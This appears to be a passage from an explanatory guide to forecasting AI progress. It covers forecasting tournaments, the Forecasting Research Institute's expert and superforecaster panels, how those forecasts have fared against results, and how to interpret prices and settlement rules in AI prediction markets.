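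The participants made new forecasts in 2022. The June 2023 MATH result of 69.6% fell within their range, but the MMLU result was again far outside it. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he ranked Hypermind below Metaculus, his own forecasts, and the AI experts and superforecasters in a separate tournament. The comparison with Metaculus rests on only two questions, and Hypermind did better on one of them. A former participant suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores had led less informed people to forecast too low. Another reader wondered whether some participants had not updated their old forecasts.

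### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Metaculus started a larger contest in December 2020. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Metaculus, 2020) offered $50,000 in prizes, including $6,500 for essays. It had three rounds of about 30 questions each, on what would be true 6, 12 and 24 months after the round opened. The questions covered benchmarks, computing hardware, numbers of research papers, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies.

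Under Metaculus's rules, each round had prizes for its top five forecasters, and the largest set, from $7,500 down to $1,500, went to the top five overall. Sixth place won nothing, so people near the cut-off had a reason to take risks. To qualify for a prize, participants had to answer every question in the round, and in two rounds they also had to leave at least three comments. They had two months to forecast and could not enter a parallel contest on Hypermind. That contest, separate from Steinhardt's, had 26 questions and prizes worth about $7,000, according to ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023*.

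Participants also had to answer long-range questions that would resolve after the organisers had paid the prizes. Metaculus said these might be the most important for understanding the future of AI. But they did not affect the rankings, so a participant who wanted only the money could enter almost any forecast.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the results for Open Philanthropy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. For each one, Prieto found the percentile of the aggregate distribution at which the true value fell. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, the true values should be spread evenly over the percentiles. Over all 69 questions they roughly were, but errors in opposite directions offset each other. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing and in the number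 of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic measures, but chance could explain this.

The results may not show that AI was improving faster than expected while its effects on the world lagged behind. Prieto doubted that all the measures were relevant. One hardware question used a list of the world's top supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations rather than AI, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most questions also resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out or very soon afterwards.

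The forecasts were not very accurate. Their average log score was 0.701, where a flat distribution over the question's range scores 0, and about 70% of them scored above 0. The average for all Metaculus questions about quantities was 2.17. Forecasts that were too high were often far too high. True values fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, whereas with calibrated forecasts they would fall below the 10th only a quarter as often as between the two. Accuracy did not depend on whether a question looked ahead less than a year or about two years, or on the number of people who answered it, which ranged from 25 to 100.

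Forecasts of quantities in an earlier set of AI questions, which Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020 for top forecasters and AI safety experts, had an average log score of 1.766. That average covers only 11 questions, which differed from the later tournament's, so it is weak evidence that an invited group does better than an open contest with prizes. Prieto thought the tournament's questions might have been harder, or that forecasters might have put less effort into them. Awarding prizes to only the top five may also have encouraged overconfident forecasts.

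### The ACX contest

The best-known yearly contest that includes AI questions grew out of the predictions Scott Alexander used to publish on his blog, now called Astral Codex Ten (ACX). Participants can update their forecasts all year on Metaculus, which hosts the contest, but only the forecasts standing at an early deadline count towards prizes. Metaculus' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest* (2025) set the deadline at 31 January and raised the prize pool from $2,500 to $10,000. With a single deadline, people can do well without following the news all year, and everyone forecasts with similar evidence. But the contest does not reward people for noticing changes after January.

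The deadline for the 2026 contest was 17 January. Readers suggested all the questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* lists ten prizes of $150 to $700 for the best suggestions, $3,000 in all. Participants could enter a bot in addition to their own account. The AI questions included whether the United States would enact an AI safety law or executive order, and whether an AI song would reach the top 20. In the comments, one reader said their forecast for the song question ranged from 5% to 80% depending on what counted as an AI song. Someone then pointed them to the resolution criteria. Another reader complained that their favourite question of 2025, about AI and a Starbucks order, had been annulled.

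A third reader had skipped eight questions and hoped to be scored as if they had copied the crowd on those questions. Under Metaculus's usual tournament rules, a skipped question counts as an average performance, which is usually worse than copying the crowd. The average participant can be easy to beat. In the 2023 contest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?*, answering 50% to everything would have been slightly better than getting the mean score on each question. The median of the 56 superforecasters who entered was at the 70th percentile.

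Peter Wildeford, who often finishes in the top 20 or so, won in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* counts 2,975 participants and reports that the best bot came ninth. Wildeford and the other leaders each received about $100, or 1% of the pool. Prizes this small and evenly spread give people little financial reason to exaggerate their forecasts, though someone who cares only about coming first still has a reason to do so.

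Luck strongly affects the ranking, because only 32 yes-or-no questions resolved with a clear answer. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* gives the crowd's average Brier score as 0.17 and its author's as 0.21, which placed 218th. In Metaculus's quarterly tournaments, the same author came 2nd of 838 at the end of 2023 and 552nd of 709 the next quarter.

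## Running a panel of experts and superforecasters

The organiser of a panel chooses the forecasters, invites them by name and usually pays them. The organiser can then compare professions, ask for detailed explanations, and return to the same people months later to see who has changed their mind. Contests like the ACX one are open to anyone, so their results don't show what AI researchers or economists think.

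A panel is expensive and slow to set up, and its results depend on who the organiser considers an expert. Most earlier surveys of AI experts invited people who had published at leading machine-learning or computer science conferences. These researchers know how the models work, but they may know little about how quickly hospitals or law firms adopt new software.

### Recruitment, pay and written reasons

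The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the organisers listed candidates from four groups: highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. Invitees could recommend colleagues, which added 172 names.

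Most candidates did not take part. Of the 1,640 industry professionals on the final list, 57 (3.5%) completed at least one survey. The share was highest among policy researchers, at 11%. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) contacted 4,866 experts for a separate survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, and 147 (3%) finished it, but 38 of the 54 superforecasters they approached took part. The experts on a panel are therefore partly self-selected, like the respondents to an open survey.

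Reweighting can correct for differences that the organiser can measure. Suppose half of the invited economists are senior, but only a quarter of those who reply are. The organiser gives each senior reply a weight of 2 and each junior reply a weight of two-thirds. If senior economists expect AI to assist with 10% of work hours and junior ones expect 20%, reweighting lowers the average from 17.5% to 15%. Karger and colleagues reweighted their economists by experience and continent, because those who replied were more junior and more often European than those invited. LEAP's organisers also reweighted their experts, and the main conclusions stayed the same in both projects. But reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as enthusiasm about AI. If people who are excited about AI are more willing to spend an evening forecasting it, they will be overrepresented among both senior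 and junior economists.

The economics survey took eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour for five to ten hours, and superforecasters $60 an hour. At eight hours each, the 147 experts alone would have cost nearly $120,000. Members of the public received $30 or $40 for the whole survey. Hourly pay does not depend on how well people forecast, so the team added prizes for the best written explanations. LEAP's organisers instead tie rewards to accuracy through a proper scoring rule, which is possible only for questions that resolve soon enough. Their surveys are also shorter. In the first three, the median time spent was 44 minutes for experts, 90 for superforecasters and 29 for members of the public.

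LEAP's members explain their forecasts in writing, and wrote 1.7 million words in the first three surveys. Readers can use these explanations to check whether two people who gave similar numbers had similar reasons. In the fourth survey, for example, some forecasters attributed the boom in data centres to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would bring companies far more revenue without more staff. The explanations also make it easier to notice when people misread a question. LEAP's organisers dropped a question about AI in school lessons because so many forecasters had misunderstood it.

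LEAP's organisers planned to run monthly surveys, or waves, for at least three years and to repeat some of the questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Not everyone answers every time, so the median forecast can fall because optimists skipped a month, even if nobody has changed their mind. To measure change, organisers should compare only the people who answered both times.

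The organisers usually report a median for each group, which can make a group look more united than it is. In the first three waves, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. But the four fields rarely differed by more than chance would explain, so knowing whether a forecaster was an economist or a computer scientist was little help in guessing the forecast.

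### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had already run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews the tournament.

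The tournament ran from June to October. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. They then joined mixed teams, and finally each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, because they wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change one another's minds.

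After this discussion, the groups still disagreed widely about the largest risks, and most of all about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023 that superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and experts put it at 6%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025.

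| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. On the head-to-head score described earlier, the experts led by an average of 104 points per question, which is a large margin. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025, so they are not independent evidence.

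Over all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. An improvement of one standard deviation would move a person from the middle of the group to roughly the 84th percentile. The overall scores were close partly because the experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both cases the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters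 did, as they also did on AI, where it helped their accuracy.

The participants were more accurate than a comparison group of educated members of the public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts, which cancels some of their individual errors, was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual.

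Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules. If a benchmark score rose from 30% to 40% over the past year, the no-change rule predicts 40% for next year and the trend rule predicts 50%. There was weak evidence that the participants' median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule cannot have done well on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose faster than most people expected, so its advantage must have come from other questions. An organiser should calculate both rules' scores for each subject before paying for a panel's forecasts.

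### LEAP's early record

AI has already exceeded some of LEAP's forecasts about its capabilities in mathematics and programming. In the 2025 waves, the median expert expected the best score on FrontierMath to reach 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The question covered the 295 problems in what Epoch AI calls Tiers 1–3 and left out 43 harder ones. By September 2026, according to Todd, models had scored 94% on FrontierMath. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030.

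The second wave included a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and a quarter below 30%. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. The 60% forecast looks reasonable given that the event happened, but the date was a surprise. An expert who spread the 60% evenly over the years to 2040 would have given only about a 5% chance of a solution by November 2026.

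The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming tasks, would be 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. However, the set had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that the previous leading models had each solved one problem, but three between them, and that GPT-5.2's five correct answers added only two problems to that total. The range of problems AI could solve therefore grew less than the best single score did.

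In the spring of 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that any model would complete with 80% reliability on METR's benchmark by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Less than three weeks later, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Measured in doublings, that was nearly nine-tenths of the growth the median expert had predicted by the end of the year.

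Experts underestimated progress in all these examples, but the examples are not a fair sample of LEAP's questions. A forecast that a score will reach 75% by 2030 can be proved too low as soon as a score passes 75%, but it can't be proved too high until 2030. The median expert also predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and that forecast could still prove much too high. An early tally will therefore contain a larger share of underestimates than the final one. This difference in timing cannot explain the errors in the 2022 tournament, where the questions about benchmark scores had fixed dates.

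### What the 2026 waves found

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast when AGI would arrive. The organisers defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert thought it equally likely to come before or after 2050, while the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

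An expert with exactly these median views would give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%, because the 50% figure assumes that AGI happens at all. On the same assumption, they would give a 75% chance of AGI before 2065, which makes 60% overall (0.8 × 0.75). Their overall chance of AGI would therefore pass 50% between 2050 and 2065.

The organisers repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. Answers use a ten-level scale by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is level 8 ("technology of the century") and agriculture is level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

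Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by as much. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and ended up close to them. They now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. For example, their median year for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. A higher forecast of AI's impact by 2040 suggests that people expect AGI earlier, but they might instead expect bigger effects from less capable systems.

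The next two waves covered AI's dangers and benefits. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The public's median was 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

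For many questions, panelists gave separate forecasts assuming slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The table shows the experts' medians from the ninth and tenth waves. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* summarises the tenth wave.

| Outcome | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
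| US losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts thus expected rapid progress to increase both the danger and the benefits, but not to make people much more satisfied with their lives. Average life satisfaction around the world was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, whatever the speed of progress.

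Conditional forecasts like these are hard to check. If progress is rapid, nobody can score the forecasts for a slow world, and if it falls in between, nobody can score either set. The difference between the two columns also includes the effects of other things panelists associate with faster AI. For example, a panelist may imagine that a world with rapid progress also has more competition between countries, and count some of the danger from that competition.

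The ninth wave also shows how much an answer can depend on the resolution criteria. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

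### Asking about outcomes decades away

Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked until then, so an organiser who wants to reward accuracy sooner can ask participants to predict what another group will say. An expert might put the risk of extinction at 6% and predict that the superforecasters' median will be 3%. If that median turns out to be 1%, the expert's prediction is off by two percentage points. The organiser can reward the most accurate predictions as soon as everyone has answered. Organisers hope that people who try to predict a careful group's answer will think carefully about the question themselves.

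The 2022 tournament used this method, and the institute calls success at it intersubjective accuracy. In both groups, people who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of the risks. Better judges may see less danger, or participants whose own estimates were near a low median may have found that median easier to guess, because people often assume that others think as they do. The method does not reward forecasters for knowing something that the other group does not. A forecaster with good private evidence of a 20% risk should still predict 1% if that is what everyone else will say.

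Another solution is to let a person or panel decide later. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. LEAP's AGI question depends on what most of its own members will say. The organiser then doesn't need to write a perfect definition, but forecasters must predict the judge's behaviour as well as the event. A judge might be stubborn, change their standards or be unavailable. LEAP's organisers have committed to at least three years of surveys, so a question about 2050 would probably need a successor panel with different members.

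The remaining approach is to ask about shorter-term indicators, events in the next few years that should change a forecaster's view of the distant future. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2040, and thinks AI is 80% likely to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by the end of 2027 if AGI is coming by 2040, and 30% likely if it is not. The forecaster's overall probability for the indicator is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 50%. If it happens, their probability of AGI by 2040 should rise to 0.32/0.50, or 64%, and if it does not, their probability should fall to 16%.

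An indicator is useful only if its probability differs a lot depending on whether AGI is coming. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance and thinks an indicator is 80% likely if AGI is coming and 70% likely if it isn't. Seeing the indicator occur would raise their AGI forecast only to 43%. The organiser should therefore ask people for both conditional probabilities before choosing the indicators. People who disagree about AGI may also agree about every indicator, and then they will learn nothing about who is right.

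The 2022 tournament gives little support to many organisers' hope that short-term questions will identify the people to trust about the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations between accuracy and these estimates were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A reader therefore cannot use accuracy up to 2025 to choose between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%.

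Forecasters' accuracy could still be related to their views about the end of the century. The 38 questions ranged from bioweapons to hydrogen prices, and luck may have greatly affected the scores. Someone who was right about AI benchmarks but wrong about carbon capture might have an average overall score but still be worth listening to about AI. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which will let the institute compare accuracy over eight years with views about the end of the century.

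### A percentage that was not a probability

LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for AI in 2030, including a slow one, in which AI is a useful assistant, and a rapid one, in which it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP members would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* misreported these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

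A predicted vote share is different from a probability. A political analyst who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win. A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the mistake. The blogger titotal, who had earlier criticised the AI 2027 models, wrote a detailed critique.

Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. They expect 90% of LEAP members to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, which is the panelist's best answer if the organiser scores people by squared error. If the organiser uses absolute error, the best answer is 10%, because the panelist thinks that share is the most likely. Neither answer matches the panelist's own 20% probability of rapid progress. A panelist certain that progress would not be rapid could even answer 23%, if they expected 23% of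 members to choose "rapid" anyway.

titotal suspected that many people had answered the simpler question, how likely is rapid progress? The question was more than three pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and the organisers themselves had mixed up the two meanings. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to the same mistake. The average of 23% is therefore probably a mixture of predicted shares and probabilities, and it is hard to know what it measures.

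Bouchard also complained that the paper gave the chance of rapid progress without qualification, although the question asked only which of the three scenarios would be the "best matching" one. A scenario could be the best match without having come true. If AI stopped improving altogether, members would still have to choose one of the three, and most would presumably choose the slow one, even though in that scenario robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.

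The institute corrected the wording in November 2025 to describe the share of members expected to choose each scenario. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the paper, defended the question itself. The organisers want to score the answers in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast progress has been. Even a panelist who will always call progress rapid can give useful information about what everyone else will say. titotal proposed asking both how likely each scenario is and how likely each is to be the panel's most common choice. The organisers could then report the answers to the first question as beliefs and score the answers to the second.

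### What a short summary can leave out

Another dispute concerned a forecast that the organisers reported correctly. In the fifth wave, published in February 2026, panelists predicted when AI systems would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In a blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on this question.

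Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the post omitted reservations that were in the full report. Many superforecasters expected AI to win early but did not think this would mean much. They noted that the human score came from a single round in 2024, that AI systems now answered different questions, and that many of these concerned weather, sport or finance, where access to data is a big advantage. The institute also tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one might eventually win by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky win, the chance of at least one would be 64%.

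Good Judgment has a commercial reason to play down the superforecasters' defeat. The blog post did say that people disagreed about the milestone's significance, and "bullish" is a fair description of the dates. The complaint is still useful to organisers, because the three median years alone don't show that some of the people giving the earliest dates considered the test flawed. De Neufville notes that by July 2026 the institute thought AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Even 2028 may therefore have been too late a date.

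### Separating capabilities from consequences

Two people who disagree about AI's effect on the economy may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what its effects would be at that level. Forecasts of economic growth alone cannot distinguish these two disagreements. The table shows four invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
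|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 10% | 6% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Beth | 50% | 6% | 2% | 4.0% |
| Carl | 40% | 3% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Dina | 40% | 7% | 2% | 4.0% |

Amir and Beth disagree only about AI's capabilities, while Carl and Dina disagree only about the consequences. Amir's overall forecast is the same as Carl's, and Beth's is the same as Dina's. New evidence about AI's capabilities might bring Amir's and Beth's forecasts closer, but Carl and Dina would need evidence about how the economy responds.

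Karger and colleagues designed their survey to measure the two kinds of disagreement, and ran it from October 2025 to February 2026. The participants were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They gave the probability that a panel would judge AI progress by 2030 to be slow, moderate or rapid, then forecast the US economy overall and in each scenario. The scenarios described what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, and participants had to judge for themselves how quickly businesses would use it.

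The team also checked whether each person's answers were consistent. For example, someone who expects growth of 2%, 3% and 5% in the three scenarios cannot consistently expect 6% overall. The team wrote to people with inconsistent answers so that they could correct them.

On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The next table shows each group's median forecast of annual US growth from 2045 to 2049. Growth was about 2.4% a year when the survey began.

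| Group | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even in the rapid scenario, most economists did not expect the explosive growth that some theorists predict, but they did expect a large effect on work. Their median forecast in that scenario was that the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one would fall from 62% now to 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of that fall to AI, equivalent to around 10 million lost jobs.

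Karger and colleagues then calculated how much each kind of disagreement contributed to the variation in long-run forecasts. Most of the variation came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less came from different beliefs about how quickly AI would improve. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about whether such powerful AI will arrive.

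The result depends partly on the dates, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 but the long-run forecasts are for about 2050. Two people who both accept slow progress until 2030 may still disagree about what AI will be able to do by 2045, and the calculation counts this as disagreement about consequences. On the other hand, the team capped growth forecasts at 10% in this analysis, although some experts expected much more in the rapid scenario. The cap makes disagreement about consequences look smaller than it was. Asking for scenarios in 2040 as well as 2030 would show which of these effects is larger.

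## Reading prediction markets on AI

Unlike a panel, a prediction market updates its price with each trade, and traders lose their own money when they are wrong. Websites usually display the price as a probability. Before relying on it, a reader needs to know exactly what the contract covers, when it pays out and how much people are trading.

### From a price to a probability

The basic contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a Yes share in "Company X will release a new model by Friday" costs 60 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects an average payout of 70 cents, a gain of 10 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% can pay 40 cents for a No share, which pays $1 if there is no release, and also expects to gain 10 cents. Demand for Yes shares pushes the Yes price up, and demand for No shares pushes it down. The price settles where the two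 balance, so it is roughly an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by how much money they stake.

Kalshi and Polymarket match traders through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Suppose the highest bid for Yes shares is 58 cents, and sellers offer 100 shares at 62 cents and 200 more at 65. Someone who wants 150 shares immediately pays $62 for the first 100 and $32.50 for the other 50, for a total of $94.50, or 63 cents a share. The buyer gains $55.50 if the event happens and loses the $94.50 if it doesn't. The trade moves the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer from 60 cents to 61.5, but the latest sale was at 65, so a website could display either 61.5% or 65% as the probability.

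Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* shows how much the gap between buying and selling prices can matter. Before the company's stock-market listing in November 2026, a Yes share in the range from $1.50 trillion to $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents and a No share cost 37.3 cents. Buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents. The page displayed a probability of 65.5%, the midpoint of 62.7 and 68.3, but gave 68% elsewhere. Anyone whose own estimate lay between 62.7% and 68.3% had no profitable trade, so the prices could not narrow the probability any further. Buying one Yes share in each of the eight possible outcomes cost $1.14, although only one of them could pay $1. The midpoints added up to about 101%, so they are a better guide to the probabilities than the Yes prices.

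On Manifold, people trade in a play currency called mana. They can trade with an automated market maker, a formula that always provides a price, so they don't have to wait for a partner. In the simplest version, the market maker holds a pool of Yes and No shares and keeps the product of the two numbers constant. The probability of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total number of shares in the pool. Manifold uses a variant of this rule.

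Suppose the pool contains 100 shares of each kind, so the probability is 50%, and a trader spends 50 mana on Yes. The market maker turns the 50 mana into 50 Yes and 50 No shares, so the pool now holds 150 of each. It then gives the trader Yes shares until the number of Yes shares times the number of No shares is back to 10,000. That leaves 66.7 Yes shares in the pool, so the trader receives 83.3, at an average price of 0.60 mana. The probability is now 150/216.7, or 69%. If the pool had started with 1,000 shares of each kind, the same purchase would have raised the probability only to 52%.

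### Which AI questions trade

In the largest regular AI market, people bet on which company will have the best model at the end of the month. "Best" means first on the text leaderboard of Arena, a website that ranks models by users' comparisons of their answers. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), Anthropic won on Polymarket every month from February to September 2026, and Google won in October. Volume fell from $36.3 million in December 2025 to $4.2 million in October. The table gives examples of what people trade.

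| Question | Exchange | Volume | How it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with the best model, October 2026 | Polymarket | $4.2 million | Arena's text leaderboard |
| Best named model, October 2026 | Kalshi | $97,000 | Arena's text leaderboard |
| Whether any model reaches a given Arena score by the end of 2026 | Polymarket | $95,000 | Arena's text leaderboard |
| Anthropic's valuation when it lists | Polymarket | $319,000 | The company's market value |
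| Which AI 2027 predictions come true by late 2026 | Manifold | 5,600 mana | The market's creator decides |

Traders also bet on release dates, for example on whether OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. Kalshi and Polymarket have listed contracts on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. Such a contract is easier to settle than one about AGI itself, but its price also depends on OpenAI's reasons for making or avoiding the announcement.

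Reported trading volume can be much larger than the amount people spend. DeFi Rate counts Kalshi contracts at their $1 face value, so someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 1 cent each spends $10 and adds $1,000 to the total. High volume on a company may also have little to do with its chance of winning. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* lists $7.5 million of trading on the Chinese company Meituan and $7.3 million on the French company Mistral in Polymarket's January 2026 market, more than half of the $29 million total. Google, which won, accounted for $1.7 million. Some of the trading on unlikely winners may have come from people buying No at 99 cents or more for a small, nearly certain profit.

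### When a price misleads

In a thinly traded market, the price may reflect a few people's opinions or news that is days old. The market on Arena scores had drawn $95,000 in total, but Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* records only $38 of trading in the last 24 hours. Traders earn little by correcting prices in such a market. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that a skilled trader may spend hours finding and studying a mispriced market, and then invest only a few thousand dollars before the error disappears. The founder of one company said its trading bot had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, but did not expect to repeat this because the bot had already made the easy profits.

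Prices can also stay wrong because a correct bet ties up money until the contract settles. Suppose a Yes share costs 95 cents and pays $1 in a year if the event happens. A trader who is 99% sure of the event expects a return of 0.99/0.95 − 1, or 4.2%, barely more than the 4% available from a safe investment. If the exchange charges a fee of 1 cent a share, the expected return falls to 3.1%, and the safe investment is better. At 4% interest, a Yes share on an event that is sure to happen is worth about 96 cents today if it settles in a year, and 82 cents if it settles in five years. An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on open positions.

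The same calculation applies to events that almost certainly won't happen. If a contract on an impossible event a year away trades at 4 cents, someone who bets against it pays 96 cents to gain 4, again a return of only about 4%. A price of 4 cents on a dramatic AI event may therefore mean a 4% chance or practically none.

Markets often overprice unlikely outcomes for other reasons too. Under this "favourite-longshot bias", events priced at 5 cents happen less than 5% of the time, and events priced at 95 cents happen more than 95% of the time. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) cites possible causes including a taste for risk, misjudged probabilities and differences in what traders know. It finds that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket varies by subject, time to settlement and trade size. In Kalshi's political markets, prices on larger trades were compressed further towards 50%, so a large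 trade is not a reliable sign of better information.

*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites Akey and others, who found an especially large bias in weather markets. It warns that pooling markets can hide opposite errors at the two ends of the price range. A reader should therefore not correct an AI market's price using a curve fitted to political or weather markets.

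### Settlement by leaderboard

Kalshi and Polymarket can settle differently even when they use the same public leaderboard, because Polymarket's contracts are on companies and Kalshi's are on particular models. On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena with 1,539 points, followed by two other Google models, Argon with 1,528 and Neon with 1,523. If Argon had overtaken Carbon, a bet on Google would still have won on Polymarket, but a bet on Carbon would have lost on Kalshi. Someone who had bought Yes on Carbon and No on Google as a hedge would have lost both bets.

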